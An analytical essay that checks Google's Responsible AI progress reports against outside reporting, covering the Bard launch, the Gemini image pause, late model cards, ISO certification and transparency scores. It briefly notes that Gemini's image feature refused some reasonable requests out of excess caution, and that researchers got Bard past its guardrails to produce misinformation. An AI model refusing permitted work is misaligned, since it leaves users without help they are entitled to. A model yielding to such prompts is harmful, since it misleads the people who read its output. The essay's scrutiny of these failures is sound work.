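1. **End use.** They considered whether the surveillance was targeted, mass or indiscriminate, whether it took place at home, at work or in public, and what data it collected.
2. **User.** They asked whether a government, a company or an individual would use the technology, and whose rights might conflict. Google gave the example of contact tracing, which might be more acceptable during a pandemic than in normal times.
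3. **Mitigations.** They looked for safeguards, such as a contract that required face blurring, training for the people operating the system, or an independent organisation to monitor its use.

A city might want software to count passengers on station platforms. The cameras would film everyone in a public place on behalf of a government, which is a reason for caution, but the city could blur every face and still get its count. If the police then asked for software to find named people in the same footage, the faces could not be blurred, so reviewers would have to rely on legal limits and outside monitoring, or refuse the request. An outsider who knew the test could follow this reasoning and identify any mistaken step.

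Google did not say which combination of answers to the test would lead to a refusal, and its worked example was Dynamic World, a satellite dataset of land use that is a much easier case than police cameras. A year later, Google listed surveillance and biometrics among the areas that reviewers paid particular attention to, but it did not report in its governance chapter whether the trial had succeeded.

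The reports from February 2025 onward still include some information about privacy. The February 2025 report describes privacy checks before launch and research on AI assistants that share only the information appropriate to a situation. The next edition explains that users can choose whether to connect their personal data to Gemini. These measures protect people who use Google's products, but not a passer-by filmed by someone else's camera, who has no account or settings to change.

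Google may still use the 2022 test internally, since removing a public promise does not in itself change the guidelines that reviewers work from. Google also said its work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of human rights. But approving a project that failed the test would no longer break a specific public commitment on surveillance.

In a 2020 blog post, Google cited its refusal to sell general-purpose facial recognition as an example of how its principles ruled out some applications, including surveillance that violates international norms. Google did not confirm in either of the last two reports that the refusal still stands. Outsiders can still check what Google Cloud sells, but they no longer know which principle, if any, would rule out selling such a service.

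### Four layouts in seven editions

The format has changed more often than the principles. The 2019 and 2020 editions have chapters on education, technical progress, internal processes, and outreach. The 2021 to 2023 editions have chapters on governance, research and tools, product impact, and global policy.

Google printed the full list of principles in each of these five editions and often connected a decision to a particular principle, though it never organised a report principle by principle. In its account of the translated Wikipedia biographies, for instance, Google linked the research to the principle on unfair bias, the data card to accountability, and the public release of the dataset to scientific excellence. A reader could look up the principle and judge whether the work fulfilled it.

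In February 2025, Google switched its report to the four functions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. "Govern" covers policies and launch decisions, "map" the identification of risks, "measure" testing, and "manage" safeguards. The format is clear and makes Google easier to compare with other companies that use the same headings, but it is less helpful for finding out who decided what. Google referred to "executive reviewers" without naming their committee, and by then it had broken up its central review team.

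Google used the NIST headings for one edition. In February 2026, it divided its governance into seven parts: research, policies and frameworks, testing, mitigation, launch review and reporting, monitoring and enforcement, and governance forums. It named review bodies again, though not the ones from 2021, and did not mention NIST. With some effort, readers can match most of the seven parts to NIST's four functions, with testing under "measure" and mitigation under "manage". But Google had given common standards as one reason for the earlier change, and that reason would be more convincing if it had kept the NIST format for a second year.

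### Four pages of benefits

Four of the 16 pages in the February 2026 report are about the good that AI can do, with an overview and case studies on scientific research, flood forecasting and screening for eye disease. The previous report had no such section.

This was partly a return to an earlier habit. According to the reports' tables of contents, the "product impact" chapters took up two of 16 pages in 2021, five of 38 in 2022 and nine of 40 in 2023, not counting end notes and appendices. "Product impact" can include safeguards as well as benefits, so the shares are only roughly comparable. The space left for governance, research and policy changed more, falling from 31 pages in 2023 to 12 in 2026, including the cover, foreword and conclusion.

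Google has a reason for including this material. It says on its public policy site that people have come to associate AI responsibility with avoiding risks, but that it also means improving lives and tackling social and scientific problems. Richardson and King made the same argument when they announced the 2026 report. This view of ethics is defensible, and in 2022 Google's reviewers were already weighing the harm of not launching.

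The benefits Google describes are weak evidence of safety practice, because a careless company can also make a useful product. Flood warnings in Nigeria, for example, don't show whether Google tested Gemini properly. The page on eye disease is more informative than the others because Google described the stages of the rollout: checks against past cases, a large study in India and Thailand, and clearance from regulators. An outsider could verify at least the regulatory clearance.

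Claims about benefits need the same scrutiny as any others. Google mentioned flood forecasts for 700 million people in the foreword, but for more than 2 billion on the page about floods. The two numbers may count different things, but Google did not explain the difference. On the same page, it described a $7 million UN programme in Nigeria that can use Google's forecasts to release aid before a flood, but the programme's first activation, in 2025, relied on national data.

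### What readers can still follow

The table shows which subjects continue through all seven editions.

| Subject | 2019 to 2023 | February 2025 | February 2026 | Can readers follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or data cards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of users' data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work with outside experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who reviews projects | Yes, in varying detail | Executives, with no committee named | New bodies named | With difficulty |
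| Full text of the principles | Yes | Themes and a link | Link | Only through the link |
| Excluded applications | Yes | No | No | Stops after 2023 |
| Surveillance | Yes, at least as an exclusion | No | No | Stops after 2023 |
| Number of reviews | In four of five editions | No | No | Stops after 2023 |
| Number of staff trained | Yes | No | No | Stops after 2023 |
| Unfair bias | Yes | Briefly | No | Stops after February 2025 |

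The topics that continue across editions are mostly activities that Google describes without consistent figures. For example, the reports show that Google still publishes model cards, but not what share of its models have one.

Staff training was one of the few subjects for which every early edition gave a number. In 2020, Google reported that more than 10,000 employees had taken its main course on the AI Principles. A year later, it put the total for its courses on the principles at more than 19,000. By 2023, it counted 20,000 people who had completed a set of puzzles and about 1,800 who had taken a newer course, so the figures were already hard to compare from year to year. In February 2025, Google gave a figure for public AI education, $120 million, but none for training its own staff.

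The disappearance of unfair bias as a topic is more surprising, because it was the main subject of the early editions and avoiding it is still one of Google's principles. The February 2025 edition has only a few mentions of it, including one about a test of the Gemma models, and the words "bias" and "fairness" do not appear in the 2026 edition. The company may be doing as much work on the problem as before, but the 2026 edition contains nothing on whether Google's image generators still favour lighter skin, as Imagen did in 2022.

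Keeping the reports up to date justified some of this difficulty. A 2019 layout would not have suited AI agents and severe risks, and a company that could never revise its principles could not correct its early mistakes. But Google could have made the changes without leaving readers to reconstruct them. Accounting rules generally require a company that changes its methods to restate earlier figures so that investors can compare the years. Google could have done something similar on a single page of the February 2025 report, listing each old principle, what had replaced it and why, along with a last set of figures on the old basis.

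## Checking the reports against what happened

Outsiders can compare Google's reports with events that employees, journalists or lawmakers have described, although they can't inspect the company's reviews. Six cases from 2020 to 2025 allow this comparison, and a dispute in 2026 allows an early test of the latest edition.

Each claim gets one of four verdicts. It is confirmed if outside evidence supports it, contradicted if outside evidence shows it is wrong, and untestable if no public evidence can settle it. It is incomplete if it is accurate as worded but leaves out something that would change a reasonable reader's opinion.

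### Timnit Gebru's departure

In the 2021 edition, Google wrote that it had made several changes after "a prominent researcher left Google in the past year". Google didn't name the researcher, but the changes suggest it meant Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team until December 2020.

Gebru and Google disagree about how she left. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru said Google fired her after she sent colleagues a message accusing it of paying lip service to diversity and inclusion. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that Google had accepted.

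The 2021 passage also omits a dispute over a research paper. *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reported that Google had asked Gebru to withdraw a paper she co-wrote on the ethics of large language models. The paper warned that such models could produce abusive or discriminatory language, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article from April 2023 reprinted by Communications Today.

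This omission matters more than the choice of verb. Elsewhere in the same edition, Google reported that senior executives had ruled against launching any large language model without a full review. Had readers known that Google had recently stopped its own specialists from publishing a warning about the same technology, they might have concluded that the executives had taken the warning seriously, or that Google preferred to keep such warnings private.

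The changes are easier to check. In February 2021, Google finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure, and Dean announced new policies in a memo. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) lists four: a simpler process for publishing research, more staff working on employee retention, new procedures for sensitive departures, and a link between senior executives' pay and diversity goals. The first three match changes in the 2021 edition. CNN's report on the memo, carried by the television station KTVZ, mentions a plan for "more than doubling" the retention staff, and Google later wrote that it had "more than doubled" them. Only Google has said that it completed this increase, but it did announce the plan beforehand.

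Google declined to say what the inquiry had found, but Dean apologised, writing that the company "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity". The passage in the 2021 edition mentions neither the inquiry nor the apology.

It also mentions only one researcher. On the day of Dean's memo, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. A source told Axios that Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the team lost both its leaders in three months, which is a greater loss than the departure of one prominent researcher.

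A later case raises doubts about Google's promise of a more consistent and transparent review process for research. In January 2022, according to Communications Today, Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time employee and university professor, publish a critical paper. He argued that the largest models were more vulnerable to attack and posed unusual privacy risks. Reviewers asked for substantial changes, and he released the paper through the École Polytechnique instead. He resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship" as one of his reasons.

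*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, includes a milder account, possibly of a different paper. In that account, Google questioned his use of its name on the research, and he volunteered to drop it. One dispute can't show whether the process became more consistent, since a consistent process can also reject papers. But it suggests that critical work on large models was still hard to publish under Google's name.

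The changes are therefore confirmed as commitments, but Google's account of what led to them is incomplete.

### Bard

In the 2023 edition, Google wrote that it had launched its chatbot Bard gradually and only after "extensive adversarial testing". The Bloomberg and New York Times investigations describe a much more troubled launch. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers, and the Times to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Some people may have spoken to both outlets, so the accounts may not be fully independent.

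Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked employees to try the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar", Insurance Journal reports. Another found that, when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash. A third thought its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

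These complaints support the claim that Google tested Bard, since some came from a test that Google organised. But the 2023 edition leaves out how bad some of the results were and that the company's own reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

In March, two members of the Responsible Innovation team recommended blocking Bard's release. According to Communications Today, people familiar with the process told the Times that Jen Gennai, the team's director, then removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down the severity of the risks.

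Gennai disputed part of this. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the analysis, added further risks to it, and sent it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Neither article reports her denying that she removed the recommendation. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

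Her explanation only partly fits the process Google had described in 2020, in which the central team decides how to proceed and passes the hardest cases to senior executives. Sending Bard to senior leaders was consistent with this process, but telling reviewers they had no say over an experiment departed from it and removed the most important part of their advice before the decision.

The executives were under pressure too. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told members of the Advanced Technology Review Council that the chief executive was pushing hard to release Google's AI. In a recording the Times reviewed, Gennai summarised Walker's message to the council as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." She also said some executives had promised to maintain safety standards. Google ended the 2023 edition by rejecting the idea of a competitive race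 and writing that what mattered most was "the race to build AI responsibly". The recording suggests competition mattered a great deal, including to the committee at the top of the review process.

The Bloomberg investigation also gives figures for what counts as good enough, which Google's own account of Bard does not. Google scores its products' readiness in several areas. In December 2022, Gennai told her team that some areas, such as child safety, still required 100 per cent, but 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for fairness. She was speaking about product launches generally, so these may not have been Bard's final targets.

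In the 2023 edition, Google wrote that it releases generative AI products to the public only after they incorporate "recommended or conditional mitigations". This could be true of Bard even if reviewers recommended blocking its launch, because such a recommendation is not a mitigation. Readers can't test the claim because Google did not publish the reviewers' recommendations.

Google's claim that it reviewed "all generative AI projects" in 2023 is also hard to test. In April 2023, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for research papers, Cloud's products and customer deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Google may have made reviews compulsory for generative AI later that year, which would reconcile the two accounts, but then the claim would not hold for the whole year.

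Outside testers soon found more problems. Prakash (2023), in *With the right prompts Google’s Bard can easily jump its guardrails*, reported on 5 April that a research group had got Bard to produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics. The researchers were trying to make it fail, so ordinary users presumably saw far less misinformation. But Google's adversarial testing was supposed to catch the same kind of failure, and Bard had been public for only two weeks.

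The gradual launch is easier to confirm. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023 and called it an experiment. The 2023 edition wrongly dates Bard's "initial launch" to May, although its case study correctly gives the date as "early 2023". Google may have been thinking of a wider release in May. The claim of extensive testing is incomplete, because a reader would assume that the reviewers were satisfied with the results.

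Google's reports also leave out a decision that would have made the company look careful. Google announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, three people told the Times. The 2021 edition's governance chapter describes several "tough decisions" but not this one. Google therefore leaves out more than embarrassing episodes, and a list of every refusal in its reports would probably still miss some that the company made.

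### The Responsible Innovation team

In its 2022 report, Google wrote that it had expanded the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company's Office of Compliance and Integrity. It called this "a milestone moment". In its 2023 report, it said it was working to "integrate and expand" its AI Principles work across different functions.

In January 2024, probably within weeks of the 2023 edition, news reports gave a more concrete description. BTW Media reported that Gennai, who had founded the team, had left the company and that Google was dividing the team of about 30 people. Ninety per cent were moving to trust and safety, leaving about three people. Sara Tangdall, a leading specialist on the AI Principles, had left for Salesforce the same month. The available accounts all draw on an article in Wired, so they amount to one source.

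A Google spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to OODA Loop. The company presented the move as a way to bring responsible AI into its established trust and safety programmes. No layoffs were reported.

That defence has some merit. Trust and safety was larger and had experience enforcing rules across Google's products, and Digital Watch places it in the same global affairs division that housed the compliance office. The reviewers may have gained influence by moving closer to the people who could act on their findings.

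But trust and safety mainly fights abuse of Google's services, while the Responsible Innovation team could question whether Google should offer a service at all. Someone whose main job is to stop customers misusing a product may have less time to argue against launching it. Employees did not know how Google would handle AI Principles reviews after the split, and the company did not explain.

Later reporting confirms the 2022 move, because it places the team in the compliance office. The 2023 phrase "integrate and expand" fairly summarizes Google's stated aim, but it omits that the company was about to break up its main review team, little more than a year after the "milestone".

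Neither of the next two editions mentions the team. Google's vice president for trust and safety signed both, which may mean that much of the responsibility had moved to trust and safety.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in Gemini, the chatbot that had replaced Bard, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users had found that it produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. It also refused some reasonable requests.

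Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a blog post that month. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back, and Google began restoring it for paying users that August.

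This would have made an excellent case study. In 2022, Google kept its image generator Imagen from the public partly because it tended to depict people with lighter skin. A little over a year later, an attempt to avoid that sort of bias produced a different error. Other developers face the same problem, and an honest account of how the testing missed the error would have helped them.

Neither the February 2025 report nor the February 2026 report mentions the pause. The omission is more noticeable in the first, which covers the year when Google paused the feature and brought it back. In that report, Google wrote that it had "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities" and used incidents to improve how it identified risks. The pause supports the first claim, since Google withdrew the feature quickly. It would also have illustrated the second if Google had described what it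 changed.

The report covers two closely related subjects. Google praises the model card for Imagen 3, the image generator it used when it restored the feature, and describes releasing products to a small share of users first, such as Gemini Advanced subscribers. But its case study of a careful launch is NotebookLM, a research and writing assistant that had caused no comparable controversy.

The claim about crisis response is incomplete because Google left out a well-known incident from 2024. It did not have to cover every incident that year, but this one was so public that secrecy could hardly have been the reason for omitting it.

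### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late documentation

In the February 2025 report, Google said model cards and technical reports "are published regularly". It also said it publishes cards for its most capable models, partly to help "policy leaders assess the safety of a model".

The next month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. It published the card in mid-April, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available.

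Members of the public were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a safety document is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a system, even though there is some reason to wait while a model is still changing and its documentation could go out of date. Google had also called Bard an experiment when it explained why reviewers should not say whether to launch it. In both cases, Google used the label to justify a weaker check on a product that people outside the company could use.

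In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Model cards were supposed to help policymakers, but the lawmakers objected that Google had published the model's card too late and disclosed too little about outside testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

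"Regularly" is too vague for this delay to contradict it, since a company could publish every card a month after launch and still be publishing regularly. The claim is incomplete because Google did not say when readers could expect a card, and timing became the main point of dispute. Google was presumably aware of the issue, since the report also mentions that the company had joined a Partnership on AI working group on how developers document their models.

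A year later, Google wrote that it had published a report on Gemini 3's severe risks "to accompany the launch". This claim is easier to check than "regularly", because anyone can compare the dates of the report and the launch. But Google did not mention the trouble over Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers cannot tell whether it had made publishing at launch a rule or had simply done so for Gemini 3.

### SynthID's text watermark

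In its February 2025 report, Google said it had released the code for SynthID's text watermarking tool. This is easy to confirm because anyone can download the code from Hugging Face or GitHub, two sites where developers share software.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words or parts of words. SynthID uses a secret key to influence these choices slightly, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. A detector with the key checks for the pattern and classifies the text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. Developers can adjust its thresholds to make false alarms rarer, but the detector will then usually miss more watermarked text.

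As Google explained, the release lets developers recognise text from their own models. They can't use it to identify text from Gemini, because Google keeps its own keys private. The release also doesn't show how well the watermark survives when someone rewrites the text, though researchers can now use the code to test that.

Google wrote on one page that it had "open-sourced SynthID", which overstates what it released. SynthID marks text, images, audio and video, but the release covered only text. The case study two pages later describes the release correctly, as does the February 2026 report.

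### An early test of the 2026 report

The dispute over Google's AI contract with the Pentagon, which Fortune covered in May 2026, is the event that bears most clearly on the February 2026 report so far. One complaint was that Google cannot veto how the Pentagon uses its AI.

In the report, Google described policies against harmful uses of its AI and said it monitored for "misuse of our consumer products". That statement covers only consumer products, so a military contract does not contradict it. But the report's account of enforcement does not explain how much control Google keeps when the customer is a government. If the complaint is accurate, Google keeps very little in this case. The account is therefore incomplete, though we would need to see the contract to know by how much.

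The report contains few promises that can be checked against later events. Two of its plans are scheduled for 2026: an automated materials science laboratory in Britain and the expansion of a flood relief programme in Nigeria that can use Google's forecasts. Outsiders will be able to see whether both go ahead, but neither has much to do with whether Google tests its models properly.

### What the sample can show

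| Claim | Edition | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after a researcher left | 2021 | Confirmed as commitments | Dean's memo |
| "A prominent researcher left" | 2021 | Incomplete | Disputed exit, blocked paper and second dismissal |
| Team moved to compliance office | 2022 | Confirmed | Later reporting places it there |
| Bard launched gradually | 2023 | Confirmed | Limited release in March |
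| Bard tested extensively | 2023 | Incomplete | Reviewers advised against release |
| Bard's "initial launch" in May | 2023 | Contradicted | Release on 21 March |
| Recommended mitigations in place before release | 2023 | Untestable | Recommendations not public |
| All generative AI projects reviewed | 2023 | Untestable | No public list of projects or reviews |
| Review work integrated and expanded | 2023 | Incomplete | Team divided in January 2024 |
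| Mature crisis response | February 2025 | Incomplete | No mention of the Gemini image pause |
| Model cards published regularly | February 2025 | Incomplete | Late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| SynthID text tool released | February 2025 | Confirmed | Public code |
| Policies and monitoring against misuse | February 2026 | Incomplete | Pentagon contract dispute |

Only one of the 13 claims is plainly wrong, and the error is in a date. Omissions are more common. Google described what it did after Gebru's departure but left out the dispute behind it, and it described the testing of Bard but left out the reviewers' advice. Someone who read only the reports would learn that Google has procedures but little about what happens when people inside the company disagree about them.

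The table does not give an error rate. It includes most of these cases because they caused a public argument, which makes problems more likely, and it includes SynthID because Google's claims about it were likely to check out. Adding ten more open-source releases would make Google look much more reliable without changing its safety practice.

The sample also misses problems that never became public. The Bard dispute and the division of the review team became public because employees talked to reporters. If reviewers objected to another product and nobody disclosed the objection, it could not appear in the table, however serious it was.

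A fairer estimate would start with claims drawn at random from each edition, before anyone knew how they would turn out. It would still be seriously limited by what outsiders can check. If they could check only 40 claims out of 100, a low error rate among those 40 would be weak evidence about the other 60, because Google would have had more reason to be careful with the claims it knew people could check.

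## Who vouches for the claims, and what the law requires

Only someone with access to Google's records could check most of the claims in its progress reports. In February 2025, Google cited two assessments by outsiders who had some of that access. One led to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The other gave Google Cloud AI what Google called a "mature" rating.

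### What the ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records with which an organisation handles AI risk. Auditors check whether the organisation has a way of assessing risks, whether somebody is responsible for it, and whether staff follow it and correct their mistakes. They do not test whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. Google Cloud's customer web page *ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

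Suppose a company decides to release any model that refuses at least 60 per cent of requests for help with weapons. It writes the rule down, puts a manager in charge, tests every model, files the results and reconsiders the rule each year. Its management system could be sound even though the rule is terrible. Certification still makes it less likely that a company has no procedure or forgets to use the one it has.

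Google announced the certification in December 2024. In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) correctly described it as covering the company's AI management system. But she also told customers it gave them further assurance that Google's AI services met industry standards for quality, safety and ethics, which is a claim about the services themselves. Two months later, the progress report shortened this to "Certified Gemini app, Google Cloud, and Google Workspace", which suggests that auditors had approved the products.

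Those three are also the only parts of the company that Google Cloud lists as certified. The list does not include Google DeepMind, whose forum approves model releases, so the certificate may not cover the decision that matters most for frontier risk. Anyone can look up the certificate in a public register, but neither Google page includes the auditors' findings, and the company refers potential customers who want to know more to its sales staff.

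### How "mature" got into the report

The rating came from Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm. In *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, Manfra and Godfrey write that Google "invited" the firm to examine its processes. Neither company said who paid, but Google presumably did, since Coalfire sells assessments of this kind.

*Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* (Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues, 2024) describes the work from Coalfire's side. In late 2023, the firm assessed Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform. It divided the NIST AI Risk Management Framework into 72 objectives and examined each one across the life of an AI system. It also held interviews to gauge Google's readiness for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and to identify major and minor failures to meet the standard before an auditor did.

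This was substantial work, but the companies published very little of what it found. Coalfire praised Google Cloud's risk-scoring method, the range of experts involved in governance, and the use of automated tests, human judges and red teaming to look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Coalfire did not say how many of the 72 objectives Google met or how many failures it found.

The word "mature" appears in the headline of Google's article and in a quotation from a Coalfire assessor, who thought the AI Principles provided "a mature foundation", but it does not appear in Coalfire's article. Neither article contains a rating scale, so readers can't tell what the grades above and below "mature" were, or whether there were any. Google's progress report also applies the rating to "Google Cloud AI", which is broader than the one platform Coalfire said it had assessed.

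The same assessor said Google's AI principles dated back more than a decade, but Google issued them in June 2018, less than six years before Coalfire published its article. He may have been thinking of earlier work on responsible AI, but the mistake is odd for someone who had just assessed the company's governance.

Manfra and Godfrey also advised other companies to write principles that "explicitly outline use cases that fall out of scope". Google removed its list of excluded applications in February 2025. The progress report it released with the new principles cites the Coalfire rating, so the rating dates from when Google still followed this advice.

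Coalfire could not have certified Google in 2023, even if it had found nothing wrong. It announced in June 2025 that it had become one of the first bodies accredited to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 (Coalfire, 2025). In the same announcement, it introduced a service that combines certification with tests of a client's models for bias, vulnerabilities and other risks. Those tests would be unnecessary if certification already covered how models behave.

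### Nobody audits the reports

The February 2026 report mentions neither the certificate nor Coalfire. Google relied instead on the outside evaluators of Gemini 3, who, unlike Coalfire, examined a model.

None of these assessors checked a progress report. An ISO auditor has no reason to count red teaming exercises, and a firm that attacks Gemini 3 doesn't learn whether Google described its review process accurately. The February 2026 report contains no auditor's statement, and there is no public sign that anyone has audited an earlier edition.

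Auditing a few important claims would not be difficult. An auditor could ask for the records behind the "over 350" red teaming exercises in 2025, check that the team counted them the same way it counted the 150 a year earlier, and publish a one-page opinion. Even a light check might have caught the wrong launch date for Bard in the 2023 edition.

### One statement, several documents

An unaudited claim can look well supported if it appears in enough places. For example, in its submission to the OECD under the reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct on advanced AI, Google (2025) linked to particular pages of the February 2025 progress report, including those on identifying risks and on red teaming. When the OECD asked whether the company publishes clear reports on its AI systems, Google answered yes and named the progress reports first.

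The links lead from one Google document to another, so a reader who follows them can find more detail but can confirm only that the company is consistent. The claim that Google has "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities" appears once in the progress report and three times in the submission, but the repetition adds no evidence.

Google made some claims more strongly in its OECD submission than in the progress report. In the report, Google wrote that it had tested one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for risks such as self-proliferation and offensive cybersecurity before launch. In the submission, it wrote "We evaluate the models" for the same risks, which sounds like a standing practice. Google described its approach in the report as reflecting "key concepts" in guidelines like the NIST framework. It told the OECD that "we follow" the framework, and cited the report as documentation.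 Both stronger claims may be true, but the report does not establish either.

The submission is more informative than the report in a few places. Google said that decisions by Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council inform model releases, while the report mentions only "executive reviewers". It also said that outside groups had designed their own tests for Gemini 1.5, some working full-time and others one or two days a week. Google evidently added these details in response to the OECD's questions, having left them out of the report two months earlier.

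The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, grades AI companies on their safety practices, based partly on whether they have reported to the G7 scheme. Google could therefore repeat a claim from a progress report in its OECD submission, and the submission could help its grade without anyone having checked whether the claim was true.

### The case that the reports are public relations

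Critics use "ethics washing" to mean talking about ethics to look responsible and discourage regulation, without doing much differently. Some coverage of the February 2026 report came close to this charge. Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini*, described the document as largely aimed at reassuring users and policymakers. PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* said that Google seemed as focused on "proselytising" the benefits of AI as on reducing its harms.

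Google's control over the reports is a better reason to doubt them than their promotional tone, since a careful company may also want to advertise. Google decides what to measure, which cases to describe and when to stop publishing a figure, and nobody outside the company has to approve the result. It stopped giving review totals after 2023 and has described no refused project since then. A report produced this way would look reassuring whether or not the work behind it was good.

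If the report's main effect is to persuade governments that Google has AI risks under control, it can serve as public relations even if no one at Google is lying. The people who test the company's models may be excellent, and the people who write the report may believe everything in it.

Defenders of such reports can answer that public claims have consequences inside a company. An employee who thinks a launch is reckless can point to a published commitment, as Google staff did when they cited the old principles to oppose projects. Outsiders can use the commitments too, and the British lawmakers who criticised the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a stronger complaint because Google had promised to be open about testing. A false statement may also be illegal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed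 company that misleads them about something important.

The legal part of this reply is strong only for precise claims, because American courts tend to treat general boasts as sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. If Google had invented the 350 red teaming exercises, it would have a serious legal problem, but it would be very hard to prove in court that its approach was not "rigorous". A company can therefore avoid legal risk by being vague as well as by telling the truth, and the reports contain many vague claims.

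### A worked example with invented numbers

The two sides disagree about how likely a careless company would be to publish the same report. A likelihood ratio makes the disagreement clearer. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's original odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, so the odds are 1 to 1. All the percentages below are made up.

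| Evidence | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company writes that it tests its models rigorously | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 51% |
| It has a certified management system | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| An independent auditor confirms its account of its tests | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| It reports delaying a profitable launch after a failed test | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |

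The first statement barely changes the reader's belief, but the last changes it a lot because a delay costs money and employees could expose an invented one. This holds even though most careful companies would not make the last statement in a given year.

Not reporting a delay is also evidence, though weaker. If 30 per cent of careful companies report such a delay, 70 per cent do not, compared with 95 per cent of careless companies. The ratio is about 0.74, which lowers the reader's belief that the company is careful from 50 to 42 per cent. The lack of refusals in Google's latest reports should therefore make readers slightly more doubtful, but it does not prove that Google never refuses anything.

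Repeated mentions of the same evidence can inflate a reader's belief. Google's ISO certificate appears in a blog post, the February 2025 report and the OECD submission. On the same numbers, the certificate should raise a reader's belief to 60 per cent. A reader who mistook the three mentions for independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and reach 77 per cent.

Legal risk can make a company's safety claims stronger evidence that it is careful. If 95 per cent of careful companies would write "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release", and 80 per cent of careless ones would write it without having done the tests properly, the ratio of the two shares is only 1.2. Reading the sentence then raises a reader's belief that the company is careful from 50 to 54 per cent. If the threat of exposure and punishment cuts the share of careless companies that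 would write it to 20 per cent, the ratio becomes 4.75 and the same sentence raises belief to 83 per cent. Those who call the reports public relations are in effect saying that this share is still close to 80 per cent, while their opponents think it has already fallen a long way.

The critics have the stronger argument about most sentences in Google's reports, because a careless company could write them at little risk, but the defenders are right about a minority of specific claims, such as a statement that Google does not sell a named product.

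### What outside assessors found

Independent scores might offer a way round the problem. The most detailed one on disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Several indicators bear directly on gaps in the progress reports, such as whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, the efficacy of its safeguards, and figures on how often it enforces its rules on use.

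Google scored 41 out of 100, just above the average of 40.69. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Google scored 47 in 2024, but the researchers have since replaced many of the indicators and made several harder, so the six-point drop does not show that Google disclosed less. The average fell by about 17 points, from 58.

The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, Google may disclose only about as much as its rivals do. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do.

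Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that Google supplied its own report on Gemini 2.5 for the researchers to score. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. This is a small worry, because the team had finished scoring by then and a colleague reviewed his contributions. A more basic limit is that the assessment measures openness, so a company could score well by disclosing every detail of a dangerous model.

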